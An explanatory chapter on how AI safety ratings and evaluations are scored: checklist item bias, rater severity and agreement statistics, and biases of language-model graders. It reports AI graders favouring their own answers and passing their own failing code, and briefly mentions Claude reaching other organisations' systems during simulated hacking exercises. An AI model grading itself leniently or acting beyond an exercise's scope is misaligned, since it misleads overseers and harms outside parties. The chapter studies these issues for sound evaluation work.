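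To test for the fault, you first match members of the two groups by their scores, preferably on the other items, and then compare how they did on the item in question. Suppose 40 developers answer an item about who uses their models:

| Score on the other items | Closed developers that pass | Open developers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| High | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Among the low scorers, the odds of passing are 4 to 6 for closed developers and 1 to 9 for open ones, so they are six times as high for closed developers. Among the high scorers, the odds are 8 to 2 and 4 to 6, which is again a ratio of six. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio. For each band, it multiplies closed passes by open failures, and closed failures by open passes, and divides both by the number of developers in the band:

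**(4 × 9/20 + 8 × 6/20) ÷ (6 × 1/20 + 2 × 4/20) = 4.2 ÷ 0.7 = 6**

A fair item would give a ratio close to 1. The gap here is "uniform", meaning that the difference between the groups is the same at every level of ability. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), a study of a university test, uses this definition and measures the gap as the difference in the item's difficulty for the two groups, on a scale with established benchmarks for what counts as large.

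Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this kind of test on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of overall refusal ability. To account for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect and flagged only the items with gaps larger than the biggest gap in 95% of the simulations.

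Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 of the 398 items. But when they scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one flag remained. Reproducing a copyrighted text depends largely on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with whether it would refuse to help build a weapon. The single score had mixed these behaviours, so models with the same score weren't really equal. The researchers do not rule out a real difference between developers, because the separate scores come from the same items and could hide one. Models from one developer also resemble each other, so the 32 models provide less evidence than 32 unrelated ones would.

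They also compared closed models with open ones and found no sign of unfair items, despite a large difference in average score (0.78 for closed models and 0.51 for open ones).

Twelve companies are too few to run this test properly. Even in the invented example, with 40 developers and a sixfold difference in odds, the usual significance test gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. With 0.05 as the cutoff, a checklist of 65 fair items would produce about three false alarms.

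You can still look for suspicious items. The South Korean company Naver scored 10% overall in SaferAI's study, but 90% for how often it promises to re-test its models (every three months, or when performance increases sixfold). OpenAI scored 33% overall and zero on that item. On 16 of the 65 items, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier leaders. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise. If the second explanation is right, the same promise is a weaker commitment from Naver than it would be from OpenAI.

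### How to repair a checklist

The most useful fix is to split each item about promises into two, one for what the company has committed to and one for evidence that it kept the commitment with its latest model. xAI would then get credit for promising to share test results but none for keeping that promise with Grok 4. The two totals should stay separate, because averaging them would hide the broken promises again. However, scoring whether companies kept their commitments requires much better access than most evaluators have.

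Written examples for each score level would make scores depend less on who assigns them. Wan and colleagues give an example of a satisfactory disclosure for every item. SaferAI could take its examples from its own results. On the re-testing item, Anthropic scored 100% for a schedule based on both time and computing power, while Microsoft, which promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months, scored 75%. A new assessor would find those examples easier to apply than a distinction between "substantial" and "comprehensive" detail.

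A checklist should record "not applicable" and "no evidence" separately from zero. Suppose an open developer meets 60 of 100 equally weighted items and fails 20. Another 10 don't apply to it, and there is no evidence on the last 10. If the evaluator counts the inapplicable items and those without evidence as failures, the developer scores 60%. If the evaluator removes the items that don't apply, the score is between 60/90 = 67% and 70/90 = 78%, depending on the missing evidence.

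This gives developers two new ways to cheat. They will argue that awkward items don't apply to them, so the evaluator should decide which items apply to which kind of developer before scoring anyone. They may also withhold evidence, so a company that refuses to answer should get the lowest score in its range. The evaluator's third option is to let developers meet the same aim in different ways. SaferAI does this on some items. For example, a company that does little testing of its own can get full credit for thorough outside testing.

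Evaluators need to test a range of weights. With SaferAI's four groups weighted equally, and then with each group in turn counted twice, Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in four of the five cases. An accurate report would put them roughly level. Anthropic and OpenAI are even closer, with Anthropic ahead in three cases and OpenAI in two.

Finally, assessors need somewhere to record what the checklist missed. Few people writing a checklist in early 2026 would have thought to ask whether a company's simulated hacking exercises had a live internet connection, but that connection is how Claude got into other organisations' systems. Assessors should describe such findings in words next to the score. If they could adjust the score for these findings at will, scores would no longer be comparable.

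### Fewer questions and more judgement

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, took almost the opposite approach to SaferAI. Their rubric has seven broad criteria, which assessors grade from A (gold standard) to F (substandard):

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, even when some of its assumptions turned out to be wrong.
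- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company can and will follow it.
- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

Twenty-one indicators explain the criteria, but assessors don't normally grade each indicator separately, which avoids some of the faults of a long checklist. A company that sets its danger threshold far too high should do badly on credibility, however clearly it describes the threshold. A company that promises the impossible should do badly on feasibility, though the promise might earn points on SaferAI's checklist.

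Alaga and colleagues also recommend against a single overall grade. They argue that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A on everything else. If a total is required, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria, so that one very low score sharply reduces the total even when the others are high. For example, a framework that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on all three (0.63 to 0.60), but a much lower product (0.081 to 0.216).

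The formula also multiplies each group by a weight, which doesn't work as intended. The three weights combine into one number that multiplies every company's score equally, so they can't change the ranking. To make one group matter more, the weights would have to be exponents.

The rubric is hard to apply consistently. Alaga and colleagues admit that its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that assessors may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, especially in the middle of the scale. Two people can usually agree on whether a framework mentions an annual audit, but they may disagree widely on whether the framework is credible. For an ordinary survey, Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 expert graders, though they doubt that enough would be available. They did not apply the rubric to real frameworks, so their paper gives no evidence of how much experts' grades would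 differ.

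## Scoring by one team and by several

Two careful people can score the same evidence differently, even with a good checklist. Some published ratings of AI companies come from a panel of experts, and others come from a single author. Using one team costs less, and one team can more easily keep its scores consistent. But when only one team has scored the companies, nobody can tell how much the results depend on who did the scoring.

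### What a single team can't show

If a single team scored every company, its severity shouldn't affect the ranking. But if no company gets more than 40 out of 100, the reason could be the companies' performance or the team's severity, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

An assessor's overall impression of a company can also affect its score on every item, which psychologists call the halo effect. An assessor who thinks of a company as careful may read its vague promises about security, audits and whistleblowing generously. The company's high scores would then look like separate pieces of evidence, though they partly repeat one opinion. Scoring one item for all the companies before moving on to the next should reduce this. Hiding the companies' names would help too, but anyone who knows the field would recognise most of the documents.

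Colleagues also tend to share assumptions. They have read the same papers, and may all believe that biological weapons are the main danger or that a detailed policy is a sign of a careful company. Adding another colleague to the team won't reveal a mistake that everyone there makes.

Finally, one set of scores doesn't show how large its chance errors are. A team can partly estimate them by rescoring a sample a few weeks later without looking at the old scores. This takes little work and is worth doing, but the team will bring the same severity and assumptions to the second scoring.

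### Why ESG raters disagree

There are too few AI safety ratings for a large study of how much separate teams disagree. The closest substitute is ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

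Berg and colleagues first rescaled each agency's ratings to the same average and spread, so general strictness can't explain this disagreement. Competition for the rated companies' business can't explain it either, since investors pay for ESG ratings. The main concern about credit rating agencies is that the companies they rate pay them, yet those agencies disagree far less than the ESG agencies did.

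To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They then divided the disagreement between each pair of agencies by its source:

| Source | Example | Average share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
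| Scope | Only one agency considers lobbying | 38% |
| Weights | Both consider lobbying, but one counts it for more | 6% |

The split between measurement and scope depends on how broadly you draw the categories. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies had none in common. Another set of categories raised measurement's share to 60%, and a different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. But weights contributed little in each version.

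That is a useful warning for people who write AI safety ratings, since weights are easy to argue about and change. Weights can still decide which of two companies with close scores ranks higher, as they did for Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study. But if two evaluators adopted the same weights, most of their disagreement might remain. The exact shares probably don't carry over to AI, where scope could well matter more because some evaluators score only policy documents while others include lawsuits and military contracts.

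Berg and colleagues also looked for a halo effect, which they call the rater effect. The company and the category explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding each agency's general view of each company raised this to 62%, so about 15% of the variation came from agencies generally favoring or disfavoring a company. This is leaning, as defined earlier, so adding items to the checklist wouldn't remove it.

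One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects, so one person's opinion of a company influences all its scores. But Berg and colleagues also learned that some agencies won't give a good score on a question that the company left unanswered. A company that ignores the questionnaire then scores badly on many questions, even if nobody has a bad impression of it. Both effects probably contribute to the 15%.

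Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making all the agencies use one method because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They also found that the existing ratings, though noisy, contain real information, especially about stock returns. The argument seems at least as strong for AI, where nobody yet knows the best way to measure safety. The 2022 paper suggests a compromise in which regulators would make agencies sort their data into common categories but let them keep their own methods. Readers could then at least see where two ratings differ.

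### Twenty-nine answers from one dataset

Evaluators given the same evidence and the same question can reach different answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same records, covering 2,053 players and 3,147 referees.

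Each team chose its own method and did a first analysis alone. The organisers then circulated descriptions of the methods without the results, and each team got comments from an average of about five others. The teams could revise their methods before submitting final reports. After that, they saw each other's results and debated them.

The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The final estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not readily explain the differences.

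The full range overstates the disagreement. The team with the highest estimate reported a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so its estimate was almost uninformative, and 15 of the 29 estimates fell between 1.21 and 1.39. The question was also rather vague. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games, while others adjusted for up to seven more factors, such as a player's position and height. A raw difference between two groups of players isn't the same as a difference between otherwise similar players, so some teams were probably answering different questions. An evaluator who asks several teams whether a model is "safe" should expect the same.

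Still, a reader who saw only one team's report would have had a roughly one in three chance of reading that there was no significant effect. The team's confidence interval wouldn't have reflected this risk, since it covers chance error under one method but not the choice of method. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's research speed had the same limitation.

Having several teams also helped to explain the disagreement. One team's leader noticed that some teams might have found nothing significant because they had adjusted for a player's club and league. That adjustment was doubtful because the data listed only a player's current club, while the red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had adjusted this way to rerun their analyses without the adjustment. A team working alone might never have learned that it mattered.

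### Scoring separately before talking

An evaluator can use a second assessor in two ways. In independent double scoring, both assessors score everything without seeing each other's work, and the evaluator saves both sets of scores before any discussion. Alternatively, the second assessor reviews the first one's scores, and the two discuss them until they agree.

Having a colleague review one assessor's scores takes less work than having both score independently, and it catches misread documents and arithmetic mistakes. But it produces only one set of scores, so readers can't see how much the two would have disagreed. Suppose one assessor gives a company 25% for its security commitments and a colleague would have given it 75%. The colleague sees the 25%, thinks it looks a little low, and they settle on 40%. The published table would look the same if both had independently given 40%. The final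 score is also biased towards the first score and towards the opinion of whoever is more senior.

SaferAI used review, so its 780 scores come with detailed reasons but no separate second set for comparison. Double scoring a random fifth of them, or 156 scores, would have given a decent estimate of how often its assessors disagreed, with much less work than double scoring them all.

Assessors can then discuss their scores to correct real mistakes and rewrite items they understood differently, as long as the evaluator keeps the original scores and reports how well they matched. As in the football study, assessors can also compare their methods before they know each other's results. This removes some bad methods without pressing anyone towards the most popular answer.

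### Three ratings of AI companies

AI Lab Watch is a website where one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, has assessed what leading AI companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. SaferAI's ratings come from a small team, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of outside experts.

| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | One author | One researcher per item, with two reviewers | Seven experts, who don't all grade every domain |
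| What they score | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Published safety frameworks | Safety practices in six domains |
| Separate scores for outsiders to compare | None | None | The institute keeps them confidential |
| Last update as of July 2026 | September 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

A single author can apply one standard to every company without negotiating with anyone, but the project depends on that person's time as well as their judgement. By July 2026, AI Lab Watch was ten months out of date.

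Stelling and colleagues describe SaferAI's study as narrower but deeper than the other two. That is a reasonable tradeoff, and it means a company could rank differently in each rating without anyone having made a mistake.

The three ratings are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its grades on safety frameworks, and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. In another domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, to which it added newer work and missing companies. The institute's own panel did all the grading, but if SaferAI overlooked an important question about frameworks, the panel may well have overlooked it too. Agreement between the institute and SaferAI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who worked separately.

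SaferAI's study and the institute's panel shared indicators but ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently on safety frameworks. The study put Meta slightly ahead, while the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel may have weighted the indicators or read the documents differently. However, both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the different rankings may not reflect a disagreement.

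### How the AI Safety Index uses its reviewers

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public sources and a survey, and gave it to the seven reviewers on June 3, 2026. The reviewers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Yi Zeng, and the institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averaged each company's domain scores to get an overall score.

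Reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked. This uses their expertise better than a fixed formula would, but it mixes disagreements about a company's behaviour with disagreements about what is important. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't separate the two. They can't even tell whether the reviewers disagreed, since two As and two Fs average to a C, just as four Cs do.

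Differences in severity should not change the order of companies within a domain, because each of the domain's reviewers grades every company. But they can make one domain look worse than another. Suppose Alder and Birch are now companies that deserve 2.5 and 2.0 in both governance and existential safety (preparing for extreme risks from future AI). A neutral reviewer grades both domains. The second governance reviewer is lenient and adds 0.4 to every grade, while the second existential safety reviewer is harsh and subtracts 1.2.

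| | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of severity | (0.4 + 0) / 2 = +0.2 | (0 − 1.2) / 2 = −0.6 |
| Alder | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Birch | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Alder correctly leads by 0.5 in both domains. But both companies seem much worse at existential safety than at governance, though each is equally good at both. If the harsh reviewer had skipped Birch in existential safety, Birch would have scored the neutral reviewer's 2.0, ahead of Alder's 1.9. Requiring each reviewer to grade every company in a domain prevents this reversal.

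One of the institute's main findings is that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. When the published letter grades are converted to numbers, the nine companies average 0.4 in that domain and about 1.0 in governance, the next weakest. That gap would appear if the existential safety reviewers simply graded 0.6 points, or roughly half a letter grade, more harshly than the governance reviewers. The finding is probably still right, because the reviewers also wrote that even the best three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". But the size of the gap is doubtful. Six of the nine companies got an F in existential safety, the lowest possible grade, so a harsh panel could also have hidden real differences between them.

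Severity can affect comparisons over time too. The panel was largely the same as in the previous edition, which helps, but Robert Trager joined it. Overall grades fell for four companies and rose for one. A stricter panel would tend to lower everyone's grades, so changes in the companies' ranking are better evidence than changes in their grades.

Much as with unanswered ESG questionnaires, one decision not to reply to the survey can lower several grades, because a company gets credit for completing it and its answers also serve as evidence on other indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey was probably a small part of the reason, since the reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, including "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

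The institute also tried to prevent bias against Chinese companies. American and European companies tend to publish voluntary safety policies, while Chinese companies work under more binding rules and may publish less. For each domain, the institute gave reviewers a short explanation of the relevant Chinese laws and standards. It also listed European and American rules, but told reviewers to use them only as context.

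This is a sensible way to address a likely bias before grading, but it could overcorrect by giving a company credit for its government's rules instead of its own work. The institute thinks the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. It could measure the explanation's effect by giving it to a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' grades, though that would require a panel of many more than seven.

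### Measuring agreement

Several assessors are most useful when somebody measures how closely they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two assessors give the same answer, but this can be high by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose assessors A and B each answer yes or no on the same 100 checklist items:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
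| A says no | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 items, or 0.75. A says yes 55% of the time and B 50%. If they answered at random with those frequencies, both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the items and both would say no on 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Kappa is the part of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

**kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50**

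A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two assessors had a kappa of 0.5, which is weaker than "75% agreement" might sound.

The gap can be much larger when one answer is rare, as serious safety problems usually are. Suppose both assessors find no problem on 90 items and both find a problem on two, while each finds four problems that the other doesn't. They agree on 92% of the items. But each finds a problem in only 6% of items, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Of the ten items that either assessor flagged, they agree on only two. An evaluator should publish the full table along with kappa so that readers can see where the assessors disagree.

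*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains which statistic suits which kind of score. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between an A and a B as equal to one between an A and an F, so letter grades need a weighted kappa that penalises larger disagreements more.

| Kind of score | Assessors | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories | Two | Cohen's kappa |
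| Ordered grades | Two | Weighted kappa |
| Unordered categories | Three or more | Fleiss's kappa |
| Numbers | Two or more, all scoring everything | Intraclass correlation |
| Any of these | Any number, with some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. The two formulas given earlier are its versions for rankings and for levels, and for a single assessor they gave 0.64 and 0.32. If three assessors each score every system and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores divides the error variance by three. The variance from leaning and chance falls from 9 to 3, and the variance from severity falls from 25 to 8.3. With a true variance of 16, the correlation rises to 16 / (16 + 3) = 0.84 for rankings and 16 / (16 + 3 + 8.3) = 0.59 for levels.

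An ordinary correlation misses differences in raters' average scores, as it did with the AI essay graders. In the football study, two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Their ratings correlated at 0.92, but one rater put 626 players in the lightest category and the other put 451.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between assessors who scored the same system with the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set:

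**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores. If that average is 4 for two assessors scoring the same system and 20 for two scores picked at random, alpha is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and a regulator deciding whether to block a model might reasonably want a higher alpha. The six ESG agencies' scores had an alpha of 0.55.

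Alpha would suit the AI Safety Index because it handles ordered grades and reviewers who skip some domains. The institute could publish one alpha for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. With only nine companies, the estimates would be rough but would still show whether the reviewers broadly agreed.

None of these statistics can detect an error that the assessors share. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two judges can agree because they have the same bias. If both assessors are too impressed by long policy documents, they may get an excellent kappa while overrating the same companies. Choosing assessors from different organisations and backgrounds reduces that risk, though it will probably lower the measured agreement too. An evaluator that hires only like-minded people to raise its kappa makes its scores less trustworthy.

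### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Evaluators can measure how often assessors agree and still settle disagreements by discussion, as Wan and colleagues did in the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025). Before discussion, the assessors agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They then discussed and settled the other 138.

This is better practice than most AI company ratings follow, though kappa would be more informative than percentage agreement. The final scores, which average about 41 out of 100, allow a rough estimate of kappa. If both assessors awarded points at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.41² + 0.59² = 0.52, and kappa would be (0.894 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.78. That is good for a checklist and well above the 0.50 in the worked example.

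The disagreements average nearly 11 per company. Some would raise a company's total and others would lower it, so the two assessors' totals for a company probably differed by less than 11 points. Differences of that size couldn't move IBM (95 points) out of first place or xAI and Midjourney (14 each) far from the bottom, but they could easily change the order of companies in the middle.

High agreement also doesn't show that the assessors had the right evidence. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the team had to gather the information itself because they hadn't supplied a report. If the team missed a document, neither assessor would have seen it, and they would have agreed on a score that was too low.

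Companies are well placed to catch that kind of mistake. The team gave them one week to respond to their scores, and updates followed on an average of 18.9 indicators. Some of these updates were an intended effect of the index, which aims in part to get companies to disclose more. In the previous edition, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

Companies that can object to their scores have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose the assessors make ten one-point mistakes about each company, five too harsh and five too generous, so that the total is still right. A company that gets the five harsh ones corrected ends up five points too high, while a company that never replies keeps the right total. Objections can therefore make individual scores more accurate and the ranking less fair. To catch the generous mistakes too, the team could have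 someone recheck a random sample of the points it awarded, especially for companies that objected a lot.

A second assessor also offers some protection against conflicts of interest. In October 2025, Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, took a job at Google, one of the companies it scores. The team had already finished the scores, he took no further part in the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. If Klyman had been the only assessor, readers would have had to trust that the prospect of the job hadn't influenced Google's score.

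## Using AI models as graders

A large test of AI models can produce thousands of long answers, and few evaluators can afford to have experts read them all, so many use another language model as the grader. They send it the question, the answer and marking instructions, and it picks the better of two answers, gives a mark, or marks each item on a checklist yes or no. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested many ways of doing this, and the most accurate cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

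Inexpensive AI graders bring back two old problems. The grader often comes from a company whose models are being compared, so an evaluator with no commercial ties to any developer may still use one developer's product to score its rivals. Relying on a single grader is also like relying on a single team, because running it again mostly repeats its blind spots. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders and found two that gave nearly identical verdicts on a second run but strongly favoured answers because of their position. Showing each pair of answers in both orders exposes this bias, but others are harder to detect.

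### Telling self-preference from better answers

A model that ranks its own answers above others may be biased, or its answers may be better. To distinguish between these explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. The researchers could then compare the rank an answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

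On average, graders ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other graders did. All eight did this, but to very different degrees. The third column below is calculated from the published figures in the other two.

| Grader | Comparisons its own answers won, by its own ranking | Positions gained | Comparisons won, by the others' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 86% |
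| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | 20% |

Most of the wins Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers were deserved, though it looks like the grader most biased toward itself if only wins are counted. The other graders rated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about average. Qwen's grader usually ranked its own answers below its rivals', but still rated its own too highly.

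Hiding the names doesn't stop graders from favoring their own answers, since these graders did so without seeing any names. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. Harsh graders can also favor themselves. Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other graders gave them, but it was even harsher on the other models' answers. Doctors haven't finished checking the answers, so one grader could in principle be right about its own work and the other seven wrong, but it is hard to believe that this is true of all eight.

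The bias extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open-weight models and never let a grader score its own output. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the related grader than from the other three. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from related models was easier for graders to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

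Graders can be tested more firmly on tasks where a program can check the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked graders whether computer code would pass each of 5,685 tests, then compared their verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was this high partly because GPT-5 failed mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Among problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was mostly between 7 and 15. For most other graders, the overall ratio was below 2.

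Much apparent self-preference is bad grading. A grader that gets a question wrong and then votes for its own answer over a correct one may not know the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the grader voted for it as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. They mostly tested older models, and some bias remained, especially in the larger Qwen models.

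Errors that an AI grader shares with other models from the same provider can make a comparison between companies as unfair as a preference for a familiar style can. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders pass wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. Ansari and colleagues' method would also count this as self-preference.

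A grader's bias may not change the ranking of systems if their scores are far enough apart. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.8 grader with a GPT-5.5 grader on a set of AI agents. The Claude grader gave higher scores on a seven-point scale, and the gap between the two graders was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. Even so, the graders ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92.

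### Style and length

Graders can also reward presentation. Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of five graders strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth grader, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

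The evidence on whether AI graders favor longer answers is mixed. When Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the padded ones, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve graders chose the longer answer more often than people did. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 graders.

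These results may differ because a correlation over ordinary answers doesn't separate padding from useful detail. It makes sense for evaluators to test their chosen grader on pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting. They could also strip the formatting before grading, unless they want to measure presentation.

### Agreement with human experts

AI graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two experts had a kappa (the chance-corrected measure of agreement described earlier) of 0.59, and the better AI graders had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts. Norman and colleagues point out that, by comparison, 85% raw agreement on the popular test MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48.

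Good results on one kind of material may not carry over to another. Of the 21 graders Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on a test of objective correctness. *BenGER* (2026) found that a grader of German legal answers was good enough to replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on solutions written by AI, though there were too few reviewers to be sure of the difference. Still, nearly everything graded in evaluations of AI models is written by AI, so a grader validated on human writing needs testing again on AI writing.

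An AI grader that matches the majority of experts can also hide a real dispute among them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 AI graders marked the same Thai bar exam answers. Where the examiners disagreed, the more capable graders were further from the minority view. The sample was only 15 answers, but an evaluator that replaced its experts with such graders might never learn that the experts would have disagreed.

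Even high agreement with human raters can leave a large error in the final score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It was too strict in nearly all the other cases, so it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the humans.

### Correcting for a flawed grader

An evaluator can correct for a strict or lenient grader if it knows how often the grader goes wrong. That takes some human work:

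1. People score a random sample of each system's answers without knowing which system wrote them. Two people should score part of the sample separately.
2. The AI grader scores the same answers. For each system, the evaluator works out what share of real failures the grader catches and what share of good answers it clears.
3. Graders from several developers score the full set, including at least one developer with no system in the comparison if possible.
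4. The evaluator checks whether the graders make their mistakes on the same answers.

Suppose a grader flags 20% of a system's answers as failures. The human-scored sample shows that it catches 80% of real failures and clears 90% of good answers, which means it wrongly flags the other 10%. The flagged answers are therefore a mixture:

**share flagged = 0.80 × true failure rate + 0.10 × (1 − true failure rate)**

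Setting this equal to 0.20 and solving gives:

**true failure rate = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 = 14.3%**

You can check this with 1,000 answers. About 143 are real failures, and the grader catches 114 of them. It also wrongly flags 86 of the 857 good answers, so it flags 200 in total.

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and adds confidence intervals. The intervals matter because small errors in the human-scored sample can change the estimate considerably. The estimate drops to 10.4% if the grader really clears 87% of good answers, and rises to 17.8% if it clears 93%. With 100 good answers in the sample, an error of three points either way would be quite normal.

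The denominator, 0.70 here, measures how well the grader distinguishes failures from good answers. It would be 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. If it were 0.10, a one-point error in the share of answers flagged would become a ten-point error in the corrected failure rate.

### When the grader's error rates differ between systems

Measuring a grader's error rates once and using them for every system saves on expensive human scoring, but it assumes that the rates are the same for every system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did something similar with GPT-5.4, measuring its error rates on 164 pairs of items and applying them to 65,704, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The assumption is especially doubtful in a comparison between AI companies, because a grader that favors its own outputs has different error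 rates for them than for other models' outputs.

Suppose Birch comes from the grader's own developer, and the grader misses more of its failures than of Alder's:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 20% |
| Failures the grader catches | 80% | 40% |
| Good answers the grader clears | 90% | 95% |
| Answers flagged | 17% | 12% |
| Corrected with Alder's error rates | 10% | 2.9% |
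| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 10% | 20% |

Birch fails twice as often as Alder, but the grader flags it less often. Using Alder's error rates for both models widens this misleading gap from five points to seven, because the formula divides it by 0.70. The result also looks more trustworthy, because the evaluator can say it corrected for grader error.

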